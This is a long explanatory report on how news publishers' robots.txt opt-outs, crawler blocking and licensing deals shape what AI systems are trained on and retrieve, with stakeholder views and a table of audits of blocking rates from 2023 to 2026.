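# How publisher opt-outs and licensing deals change what AI models know and get wrong

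## How news articles get into AI answers, and how publishers keep them out

A publisher opt-out is any signal that a website's owner uses to refuse AI companies permission to use its pages. A licensing deal is a contract that permits that use, usually for money. News organisations began using both in 2023. In July, the Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*). A month later, OpenAI explained how website owners could block its crawler, GPTBot, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Many publishers have since blocked such programs. Others have signed contracts or sued, and the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has found some doing both.

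These decisions affect which facts an AI system can state, and perhaps how often it gets them wrong. The effect depends on how an article reaches an answer. Some facts come from trained knowledge, which the model can state without looking anything up because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Other facts come from retrieval, in which the system fetches pages or licensed articles while it is answering and writes the answer from them. A publisher can block one and still allow the other, though public debate often treats them as the same thing.

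### Three routes into an answer

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that the town council has voted seven to four to close the public swimming pool in March. This invented example illustrates the real routes by which news articles get into AI answers.

On the training route, a crawler copies the page into a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. The crawler may belong to the AI company or to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Developers rarely use the raw archive. They work from filtered versions such as C4, RefineWeb and FineWeb, whose makers have removed duplicates and the code around the text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered Common Crawl data made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model,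 and of Meta's Llama. The pool story would be a few hundred words among trillions, and the finished model, which goes on sale months later, may or may not be able to state the result of the vote.

Articles reach answers faster through retrieval. When a resident asks an assistant whether the pool is closing, the system turns the question into a search, picks a handful of pages from an index, and passes their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes a reply, usually with links. The industry calls this grounding. The index may belong to a different company from the assistant. Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, has written that its grounding "powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market". Microsoft is describing its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, a newspaper missing from Bing's index is missing from several assistants. Microsoft's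 engineers say that ordinary search helps people decide what to read, while "grounding commits to an answer", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026). A reader who gets one paragraph instead of ten links usually can't tell that the local paper is absent or that two reports disagree.

The third route is a licensed feed, in which the publisher supplies its articles under contract. The terms determine whether the AI company uses them for training, retrieval or both. The Associated Press deal was for training. Gannett, the largest American newspaper chain, licensed articles from more than 200 local papers to the search company Perplexity, which put them into its web browser. A licence can also allow crawling, without a separate feed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington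 Post* and *Le Monde* all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing others, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements.

### What a robots.txt file does

Website owners have had a standard way of turning crawlers away since 1994. They put a plain text file called robots.txt at the root of the site, and crawlers that follow the convention read it before they fetch anything else. The invented newspaper's file might look like this:

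```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

Each group of lines starts with a user agent, the name a crawler gives when it requests a page. The slash stands for the whole site. GPTBot, which collects text for training OpenAI's models, may not fetch any pages, but OAI-SearchBot, which serves OpenAI's search, may fetch all of them. The asterisk covers all crawlers without their own group, which may fetch anything except the subscribers' pages.

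This file doesn't keep the paper's reporting safe from use in OpenAI's training, because Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, falls under the asterisk. The rules there let it copy the pool story into a public archive, from which OpenAI or anybody else can take it. When GPTBot appeared in 2023, the technology news site VentureBeat questioned whether blocking one crawler would keep a page out of training data when so many other parties were scraping the web. A smaller problem is that the second group lets OAI-SearchBot read the subscribers' pages too, because a crawler with a group under its own name follows that group and ignores the general one.

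The names matter because the companies run separate crawlers for separate jobs.

| Name | Who runs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collecting text for training |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Collecting text for training |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Filling a public archive that many developers train on |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Supplying pages to AI search |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetching a page because a user's request calls for it |
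| Googlebot | Google | Filling the index of Google Search |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) lists 63 AI-related user agents, compiled from four catalogues. A publisher who wants to refuse them all by name has to keep up with that list. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that requests the file and gets a "not found" error may assume that the whole site is open.

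Even a careful robots.txt file can leave it unclear what an AI company may use an article for. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block GPTBot but allow ChatGPT-User, as many do. When a user asks about the pool, ChatGPT-User fetches the article and its text appears in the conversation. If the company later trains on users' conversations without filtering them, the article enters the training corpus despite the block on GPTBot.

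### Google's separate arrangement

The robots.txt standard covers crawling but not what a company does with the content afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that a Google video made this point in October 2026. Publishers care mostly about how their content is used, and Google's main concession to them is an attempt to put a rule about use into a file about access.

That concession is Google-Extended, a label to which a site can attach a rule. It is not a separate crawler, and Googlebot and Google's other crawlers still fetch the pages. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) says the rule controls whether Google may train its Gemini models on the pages and whether it may use them to ground answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, its service for business customers. The rule does not affect AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with Google's search results,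 or AI Mode, the conversational version of search, because both are features of Google Search and draw on the ordinary search index. A newspaper that blocks Google-Extended can still find its pool story summarised at the top of a results page.

In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google reported in June 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Until then, publishers had few ways to keep their articles out of AI Overviews. Google noted in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its controls on snippets, the preview text under a search result, also applied to AI Overviews. But publishers who used them gave up the preview in ordinary results too. Publishers also feared for their search rankings, and Digiday, a trade publication, described how hard it was to leave AI Overviews without putting those rankings at risk.

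In the same June post, Google announced a switch in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners, that takes a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google started with some site owners in the UK and planned to extend the switch worldwide after testing. Google does not use the choice to rank sites elsewhere in Search, though a site that leaves gets no visitors from the AI features. The switch does not affect training, as the marketing news site PPC Land pointed out, so a publisher who wants out of both Gemini and AI Overviews has to opt out in two different places.

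### Paywalls, contracts and refusals

A paywall blocks both readers and crawlers, unless the publisher lets a crawler through. It can also lead an AI company to discard pages that its crawler reached. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat in 2023 that the company filtered out sources with paywalls before training. The statement is old and doesn't cover licensed text, which a publisher can deliver from behind the paywall.

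Terms of service are a purely legal barrier and do not stop a crawler from copying a page. Ponsford (2026) reported in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that some 31 UK websites added "Search-Only Contracts" to their terms in June 2026. These forbid AI companies from copying and repurposing the content. The publishers plan to bill AI companies for breaches and sue those that do not pay. A site's terms can also contradict its own robots.txt file. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 websites and found inconsistencies between stated policy and technical enforcement, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues.

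Active blocking is the only one of these measures aimed at crawlers that does not rely on their operators' goodwill. The server checks who is requesting a page and refuses to send it to blocked crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages from news sites under the names of AI crawlers and found that the refusals depended entirely on the declared name. A program that calls itself an ordinary browser gets past such a check. Some sites also block internet addresses known to belong to crawlers, often through Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. According to *AI is eating your journalism*, a guide on Journalism.co.uk, publishers can use Cloudflare to block all AI crawlers, admit chosen ones, or set a price for each visit. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and AI agents.

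### Which crawlers obey

Two research teams, Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, tested in 2025 whether AI crawlers follow robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise both studies as showing that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the instructions they encountered. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, however, say that Kim and colleagues found only "moderate compliance", and that some of the violations were due to spoofing, in which someone else's program uses the name of a known crawler.

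The two summaries are compatible, because a publisher who finds "GPTBot" in the server logs for pages that GPTBot may not visit cannot tell from the name alone whether the visitor was OpenAI or an impostor. The evidence suggests that the big developers' declared crawlers obey robots.txt, so a rule against GPTBot probably does keep GPTBot away. The evidence is weaker for other companies' crawlers. Perplexity is not on the list of companies that passed, and the *New York Times* sued it in December 2025, alleging that it had kept scraping despite repeated demands to stop. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the British review site Trusted Reviews, has disclosed that AI bots scrape the site about 200,000 times a day despite several attempts to stop them, PPC Land reported in June 2026. That figure combines all the major companies and may include impostors, so it is better evidence of the volume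 of traffic than of who breaks the rules.

Even if every crawler obeys robots.txt, a new rule affects only future visits. Pages copied before the rule existed stay in the archive, and in every dataset developers have made from it, unless someone removes them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from Common Crawl, by sampling 25,000 web addresses from each release since 2015 and checking them against the sites' rules in August 2025. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that the August 2025 rules barred CCBot from crawling. Some publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete its old copies. Where the copies survive, a model trained in 2026 could learn from a newspaper's 2019 reporting but not from its 2025 reporting.

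A publisher's robots.txt also doesn't cover copies of its work on other sites. OpenAI made this argument in a 2024 position paper for a standards workshop, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because other sites quote, review and repost what a creator publishes. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but it holds for news in particular. If a national paper rewrites the pool story, the local paper's robots.txt doesn't apply to the rewritten version.

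### Legal force

The European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive gives opt-outs a legal basis. It permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, but Article 4(3) lets rights holders opt out in a machine-readable form. PPC Land reports that SPIR, a Czech industry association, has built a national robots.txt standard on that article and recommends that publishers cite the article in the file itself. Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, including most of the largest American and European developers, also agreed to follow the machine-readable preferences that sites express.

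The United States has no such rule. Judges there decide case by case whether copying is protected by fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In April 2026, Jurcys and Fenwick cited a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies. A Senate bill of July 2025 would have made developers liable unless they first obtained consent. In March 2026, the White House instead urged Congress to leave the matter to the courts. Chang and colleagues, as summarised by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, argue that ignoring a robots.txt file may itself be unlawful.

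British copyright law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. The government had proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, like the EU's, but Jurcys and Fenwick cite a March 2026 BBC report that it had backtracked after an outcry. British publishers are left with ordinary copyright claims and contract law, which is why there are new website terms. The clearest binding measure on opt-outs came from competition law. PPC Land reported that by June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority had required Google to give sites control over their use in its AI search features. Google introduced its new switch as a result.

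### The promise of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would read a shared instruction against AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification. A site adds a group to its robots.txt file under the name `__usage_ai-training`, which belongs to no crawler. Under that name, it uses the usual robots.txt rules to list the pages it wants to keep out of training. This group would replace separate rules for each company.

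Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives start dates of 1 February 2027 for Microsoft and early 2027 for Google. Anthropic had begun work but had not named a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promised the change "in the coming months", called the effort voluntary and said its existing crawler controls would stay. Publishers will have to act to benefit. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, warns that existing robots.txt rules, including general ones under the asterisk, do not count as the new signal. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found only general rules in 64.1% of the files they collected. Microsoft will also retire its older opt-out, a pair of page tags called NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on those tags will lose their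 protection unless they switch.

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, is lukewarm about Kelley's draft. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets internet standards, and it has no official standing there. She thinks adoption by four such large companies could make it the standard in practice anyway. She objects more strongly that the signal covers only training, while the industry's attention has moved to how systems use pages when they answer. The task force's working group is still arguing over how to define those uses. The draft also has no matching instruction for search, although Google and Microsoft together run almost all of the web search market.

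Companies will also interpret the same line differently. OpenAI mentions only training in its promise. Rijo reports that Google will also apply the instruction to Gemini's grounded answers, so a newspaper that only meant to stay out of training will disappear from those answers too, but will remain in AI Overviews.

### What can happen to the fact

Say that the newspaper has closed every route it controls, and the resident asks about the pool.

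The assistant may reply that it has no information on the vote, so the resident at least knows to look elsewhere. The missing fact lowers the system's factual coverage, the share of facts about a subject, place or period that the system can state correctly.

The assistant may instead answer wrongly. It may guess, since models that lack a fact don't always decline to answer. How often a model does this, its guess rate, varies between models and depends on factors publishers don't control. The assistant may also retrieve an older page, in which the council promised to keep the pool open, and report that as the current position. The block has then changed which page the assistant relies on, and the link to that page makes the error look well sourced.

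The assistant may also get the vote right from a rival's rewritten story or a post on a residents' forum. This is source substitution, which means answering from another page on the same topic because the original report was not found or not allowed. Testers who mark only the answer will count this as a success, and will need to check the citations to see that the newspaper is missing. Substitution also requires that someone else covered the story, which is likely for a general election but much less likely for a swimming pool.

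## Four views of what blocking and licensing do

Most people agree on how articles reach AI answers, but they disagree about what happens when publishers block some routes and sell access to others. Publishers believe that accurate AI depends on reporting somebody has paid for, and that AI companies will pay only if publishers can refuse them. Defenders of an open web believe that blocking harms researchers, small developers and the public record more than it harms large AI companies. Some developers and academics think AI models lose little when publishers block them, because many pages repeat the same facts. Critics of the licensing deals worry more about the deals than the blocking, because a company that chooses its sources by contract has become a kind of editor.

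### Publishers: refusal makes payment possible

Publishers start from the cost of original reporting, since someone has to attend a council meeting before an AI model can report the vote. The News Media Association (2026), which represents British national and local papers, called high-quality news "crucial to building trust in AI models" when it urged AI firms to buy licences. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes Owen Meredith, then the association's chief executive, on the "trusted journalism that enables AI to be accurate and up to date".

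In a submission to the Competition and Markets Authority, the News Media Association argued that when Google shows an AI summary, fewer readers click through to the newspaper, which then earns less from advertising and subscriptions. The newspaper invests less in reporting as a result, leaving AI systems with less to draw on. On this account, unpaid use of journalism can make AI answers worse over time, even if they are good now.

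American publishers have made a similar argument against Common Crawl. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for newspapers and magazines, objected that the free archive harms its members' ability to sell licences. A developer has little reason to buy articles it can download for free. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete articles when publishers request it, forbid AI uses of the archive, and add publishers' contact details to the public list of opted-out sites so that anyone who needed the articles could buy a licence. These publishers, whose listed sites range from cnn.com to sleepyeyenews.com, want to sell to AI companies rather than stay out of AI for good.

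Digital Content Next, which represents many large American digital publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal demand in June 2026. Its lawyers objected that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). The lawyers mean that anyone who wants to copy an article must ask first, and that a newspaper shouldn't have to edit a robots.txt file to keep rights it already has. Jason Kint, the group's chief executive, rejected the idea that anyone may collect and resell expensive work "simply because it is technically accessible".

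Publishers value refusal mainly as a bargaining tool. A newspaper that needs Google Search to reach its readers can't block Google's crawler, which the News Media Association calls "compelled consent to crawling". The association therefore asked for separate controls for each page and each use. A newspaper could then withhold its most valuable pages from AI answers and leave the rest for readers to find, which would keep its "threat to withhold" credible. The regulator's June 2026 order to Google granted part of this request. The British Copyright Council notes in *Tender steps in the right direction* that the order also covers training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model).

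Neil Vogel, who runs People Inc., thinks blocking AI crawlers has worked. The American publisher of *People*, Allrecipes and Investopedia began blocking them through Cloudflare in July 2025. By September, "phones started to ring", he said in Flashes & Flames' *Neil Vogel on why Google must change on AI* (2025). In November he announced a pay-per-use contract with Microsoft, reported in Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*. The company said blocking bots that didn't pay had "brought almost everyone to the table", according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*. Google remained the exception. "We can't actually block Google," Vogel said at an event in Cannes in June 2026, as Axios reported in *AI is the biggest threat to media — and the biggest buyer* (2026).

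Microsoft signed after the block, which partly supports Vogel. But OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists People Inc., under its old name, Dotdash Meredith, as a partner in 2024, a year before the block. Nobody knows what Microsoft would have offered without the block. People Inc.'s sites also mostly cover food, health, homes and celebrities, so a local newspaper can't infer much from its success about what a report on a council meeting would sell for.

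Refusal gives publishers bargaining leverage only if the AI company's product gets worse without their articles, and its users get the worse product while the publishers hold out. The News Media Association warned that publishers could lack this leverage if only a few opt out, because "Google will be able to substitute in other content".

### Defenders of an open web: the wrong people pay

Defenders of an open web mostly accept that publishers have a grievance. They object to who gets hurt when publishers act on it.

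*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) argues that blocking aimed at AI companies also harms academic and non-commercial users, whom it calls "secondary victims" of a conflict between creators and commercial developers. The paper comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from. Some publishers bar every crawler with an asterisk instead of naming AI crawlers one by one. Others block Common Crawl or the Internet Archive because AI companies can download pages from there. In both cases, linguists and historians lose access to the pages too. Longpre and colleagues also expected blocking to leave training corpora with less news, fewer forum posts and a bias towards older material.

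They want website owners to be able to state how others may use a page, instead of listing who may fetch it, and they do not ask publishers to drop their blocks. A newspaper could then admit search engines and university researchers while refusing commercial AI. The shared opt-out signal of October 2026 partly allows this, but it applies one rule to all AI training, whether by a company or a university.

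Common Crawl (2024) also made an argument about competition, telling the British government that free data "allows smaller entities to compete with larger organizations" because they don't have to pay for their own crawling. A large AI company can run its own crawlers, keep what it copied years ago and sign contracts for the rest. A university laboratory can't easily afford any of this, so it falls further behind if the free archive shrinks. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, also defends the archive as a "shared historical record of the web". In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) describes its mission as opening up information that would otherwise stay "siloed in corporate or institutional hands".

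Publishers doubt that Common Crawl serves the interests of smaller players. The News/Media Alliance, citing tax filings, wrote that donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024. Skrenta wrote that donations from organisations including AI companies cover a small fraction of its needs and give donors no control over the archive. The Alliance's count includes a foundation as well as companies, which may explain some of the difference between the two accounts. The argument about competition doesn't depend on who funds the archive, because a university can use it either way.

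The Internet Archive is more concerned about the public record. Its Wayback Machine has saved copies of web pages since 1996, and journalists, courts and historians use them to check what a page contained on a given date. If a publisher blocks the archive and later changes or deletes a page, there may be no copy of the original. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls it "collateral damage caught up in the conflict between AI companies and publishers". Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says blocking the archive "won't stop AI".

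Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, says his magazine blocks it anyway because he expects whatever goes into the archive to reach the big AI companies and "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI". The journalist Andrew Deck interviewed publishers about their blocks, and none could point to direct evidence that this had happened to them. That weakens Thompson's case but doesn't refute it, because a publisher can't see another organisation's server logs and would seldom find out.

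### The view that little is lost

Skrenta also makes an argument that fits badly with the one about the historical record. "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites," he told Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*. If he is right, even without training on a very good newspaper, a model can still learn nearly everything the newspaper reported.

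OpenAI (2024) made the same argument after the *New York Times* sued it. It called news "a tiny slice of overall training data" and said no single source, including the *Times*, was significant for what its models learn. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down the disputed material, since it was facing a copyright claim. But until December 2023 it had been negotiating with the *Times* to show the newspaper's reporting in ChatGPT in real time. These positions are consistent, because other websites have had years to repeat what an old article reported, while today's news may not be available anywhere else yet.

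*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) gives the view better support. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, at two Swiss universities, trained small models with and without opted-out pages and concluded that newspaper articles "may not be as important as expected" for general knowledge. They think this is because stories are republished on other sites, and smaller publishers that have not opted out make up for much of what the major ones withhold.

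Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it, so a rival outlet may report the same council vote in its own words. OpenAI relies on this distinction when it describes fair use as being about "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone".

At least one group of developers has built models on what remains after publishers opt out. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open Swiss models whose developers applied AI-crawler blocks retroactively, removing pages from existing datasets if the website had since opted out. This approach makes sense only if the rest of the web contains most of what a model needs.

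Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, accepts that no single website matters much but argues that websites matter collectively. He says AI tools would be "meaningfully less capable" if every major publisher managed to withdraw its material. He compares the problem to emissions, which add up even though each person's share is negligible. Fan and colleagues also allow for this possibility, since they do not know whether the effect will grow as more sites opt out or as models get larger.

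Repetition also depends on someone reporting the fact first. If only one reporter attended the council meeting, other accounts of the vote probably depend on that report. If the newspaper closes, the next vote may go unreported, leaving other websites nothing to repeat. The view that little is lost is therefore strongest for facts that many people have already published. It does much less to address whether anyone will keep finding new ones.

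### Deals as editorial choices

IPPR, a British think tank, considers how the deals affect readers. An assistant that answers a question about the news from five pages has selected those pages, much as an editor selects stories. The selection may depend on which publishers have signed a contract or blocked a crawler, neither of which shows whether a news report is any good. In *AI's got news for you*, IPPR calls these "invisible editorial choices" because readers see the answer without learning why the assistant used those sources.

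After testing four AI tools, IPPR argued in *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) that AI companies were creating "a new generation of winners and losers". IPPR senior research fellow Roa Powell described the tools as a "front door to news" controlled by a few companies. Small outlets are most at risk, because a technology company can negotiate with a national newspaper more easily than with hundreds of local ones. Tobitt quotes IPPR's warning that favouring licensed publications creates "a risk of locking out smaller and local news providers". IPPR had good reason to word this as a conditional. A licensed newspaper might appear often in answers because it is large, free to read and easy to find, as well as because of its contract.

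OpenAI rejects the charge. It told City AM (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*) that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources" and respects the decision of publishers such as BBC News to stay out. This is a fair answer for outlets that have blocked OpenAI, but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses among the rest.

Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, extend the worry to the whole licensing market. The Social Science Research Council's summary of their report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, describes AI systems as "cannibalizing the content they depend on". Radsch and Montoya argue that one-off deals, copyright claims and voluntary commitments repeat the mistakes of the search and social media era. Neither they nor IPPR opposes payment itself, and IPPR wants collective deals that would cover more publishers.

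### Where the views are compatible

Some of these people could endorse one another's views. Meredith welcomed IPPR's report and used it to demand payment from Google. Fan and colleagues advise developers to obey robots.txt because doing so reduced their models' performance so little.

Publishers and Common Crawl also agree on more than their letters suggest. Common Crawl supports compensation for creators and has proposed a "fee" where an AI product makes money. Both Common Crawl and the News/Media Alliance want AI developers to honour opt-outs when they choose what to train on, and the Alliance has asked Common Crawl to print a warning saying so on its list of opted-out sites. They disagree more about copies already in the archive. Common Crawl wants the archive to stay complete, while the Alliance wants those copies deleted and reports that some members have waited more than two and a half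 years. Skrenta replies that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking their integrity, so his staff hide the pages' addresses from the public search tools and leave them out of later crawls.

The publishers' claim about accuracy and the view that little is lost can both be true if training is considered separately from retrieval. An article may add almost nothing to a training corpus and still be the only account of this morning's vote. The News Media Association itself expects fine-tuning on news to be worth much more than initial training, and compares the value of fine-tuning to that of grounding. The two sides still disagree about price, since an AI company will pay less for a fact that is easier to find elsewhere.

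Skrenta's own two arguments are harder to reconcile, because if other websites repeat whatever a newspaper reports, researchers lose little when the paper leaves the archive. He can resolve this by distinguishing the fact from the page that reported it. Ten other sites may still report the vote, but a historian studying how the local paper covered it needs the paper's own page.

### Six questions on which they part

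The remaining disagreements are largely about matters of fact.

1. Does blocking tilt what remains? Longpre and colleagues expected the remaining text to contain less news and to be older. It could also become less reliable, if careful newsrooms block crawlers more often than careless ones do. A corpus can lose few of its words and still change in this way.

2. Do models know less? Heer expects a real loss once enough publishers leave, while Skrenta expects very little. A fair test compares models that differ only in whether they trained on the blocked pages, and asks them about obscure events as well as famous ones.

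3. Does blocking affect the past differently from the present? Other websites have had time to repeat old news, and developers may still hold copies made before the blocks. Recent news has fewer copies, but an assistant can look it up if some publisher allows it. Old reporting that nobody repeated is the most exposed, especially if archives delete it.

4. Do contracts steer citations? IPPR suspects that they do. To show it, researchers would have to separate the effect of a contract from the effects of an outlet's size, its paywall and its rivals' blocks.

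5. Do answers become wrong? The publishers' warning about accuracy is most serious if an assistant guesses when the original report is missing, and the view that little is lost relies on it finding the fact elsewhere. The result probably varies by region and language, since some places have many newsrooms and others have one.

6. Who gains control? At stake is epistemic power, the ability to decide which facts and sources other people meet. Publishers hope that refusal will give some of it back to them. Common Crawl fears that it will pass to the companies that can afford their own data, and IPPR thinks that a handful of AI companies already hold too much of it.

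## How much news has been closed to AI crawlers

The reported share of news sites that block AI crawlers ranges from 7% in Brazil to about 80% among the largest British and American sites. Some of that gap is real, because big outlets in rich countries block more often than small outlets elsewhere. But the audits also measured different things, so figures of 5% and 45% can describe the same collection of text in the same month.

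Almost all the audits rely on robots.txt files, which web archives have saved for years. These files can't show what an AI company receives by other means. For example, the Associated Press has had a contract with OpenAI since 2023, but its robots.txt file still disallowed GPTBot in July 2026, according to *robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis by FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers.

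### The counts from 2023 to 2026

Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute checked the archived 2023 robots.txt files of the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of that year, less than five months after OpenAI explained how to block its crawlers, 48% of the sites blocked them and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. The OpenAI figure was 79% in the United States but only 20%, or three sites, in both Mexico and Poland. With 15 sites per country, a single site changes a country's figure by almost seven percentage points.

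Longpre and colleagues measured how much text was blocked instead of how many websites. Their 14,000 domains were the nearly 4,000 that supplied the most text to three public training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) and a random sample of 10,000 others. They weighted each domain by its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Domains that fully refused at least one AI or archive crawler supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus. News changed most, with nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains coming from sites with a full block, up from 3% a year earlier.

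All of that text was still in the corpora, because the crawls behind all three ended by June 2023, before GPTBot appeared. The percentages estimate how much text a developer following the April 2024 rules could not collect again.

In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most popular websites and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot. The rate was just over 14% for news and politics sites and 4% for shopping sites. Two months later, the Brazilian edition of *The Protocol Gap*, a series on publishers and AI crawlers, reported that the share of Brazilian news sites that refused any AI crawler was 7.2%.

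The best-known recent figure is much higher, at 79%. It comes from *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* by BuzzStream, which makes public relations software. BuzzStream checked the 50 busiest news sites in the UK and the 50 busiest in the US, with duplicates removed, and counted those that blocked at least one of six training crawlers. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, compared this with a February 2024 count of similar sites, in which 61 out of 106, or 58%, blocked at least one AI crawler.

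Three more counts date from 2026. Davis (2026), in *'Extraction without compensation'*, reports a South African study that found blocks on 30.4% of 263 news sites. In July, FT Strategies found that 57 of 70 large publishers fully blocked at least one AI crawler. HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* measured the same 1,148 news sites, most of them American, in July and September. The share refusing at least one AI crawler by name fell from 56.4% to 53.0%. HasData sells web-scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, also keeps a running count of about 500 publishers in many countries, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Just under half of those publishers block an AI crawler.

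| Audit | Date of the data | What it counted | What counted as a refusal | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | December 2023 | Top 15 news sites in each of ten countries | robots.txt, OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | All tokens in three corpora | robots.txt, any of several AI or archive crawlers | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from the largest domains | The same | 20–33% |
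| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | News tokens from the largest domains | The same | Nearly 45% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | All tokens in C4 | Terms of service | 45% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | News and politics sites among the top million | robots.txt, GPTBot | Over 14% |
| *The Protocol Gap* | November 2025 | Brazilian news sites | robots.txt, any AI crawler | 7.2% |
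| BuzzStream | By January 2026 | Almost 100 of the largest UK and US news sites | robots.txt, any of six training crawlers | 79% |
| Davis | May 2026 | 263 South African news sites | robots.txt, any AI crawler | 30.4% |
| FT Strategies | July 2026 | 70 large publishers | robots.txt, any AI crawler | 81% |
| HasData | September 2026 | 1,148 news sites | robots.txt, any AI crawler by name | 53.0% |
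| HasData | September 2026 | The same sites | robots.txt, GPTBot by name | 46.9% |
| IPTC | 2026 | About 500 publishers | robots.txt, any of 63 AI crawlers | 49.1% |

### Why the figures differ

The results from Longpre and colleagues show that the measured share of closed content depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or sites. A token count gives a newspaper with a huge archive far more weight than a weekly with a few hundred pages, while a site count treats them as equals. News is also a small part of training data. Fletcher cites an analysis of C4 by the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI in which a broad news and media category, which included Wikipedia, made up 13% of the tokens. Half of all newspapers could therefore block AI crawlers without removing more than a few per cent of a corpus.

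The figure for terms of service is as high as 45% because so many sites have restrictive terms, often written before AI was a concern. But Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore them. A crawler that obeyed only robots.txt would skip 5–7% of the text.

How much news is closed also depends on the crawler. In BuzzStream's sample, 75% of sites block Common Crawl's CCBot, 62% block GPTBot and 46% block Google-Extended, the label that covers Gemini. Although 79% block at least one training crawler, more than half still let Google train on their pages. Longpre and colleagues found an even wider spread in 2024. Among C4's largest domains, sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. If both companies had obeyed these refusals, OpenAI would have had less new text to train on than Meta.

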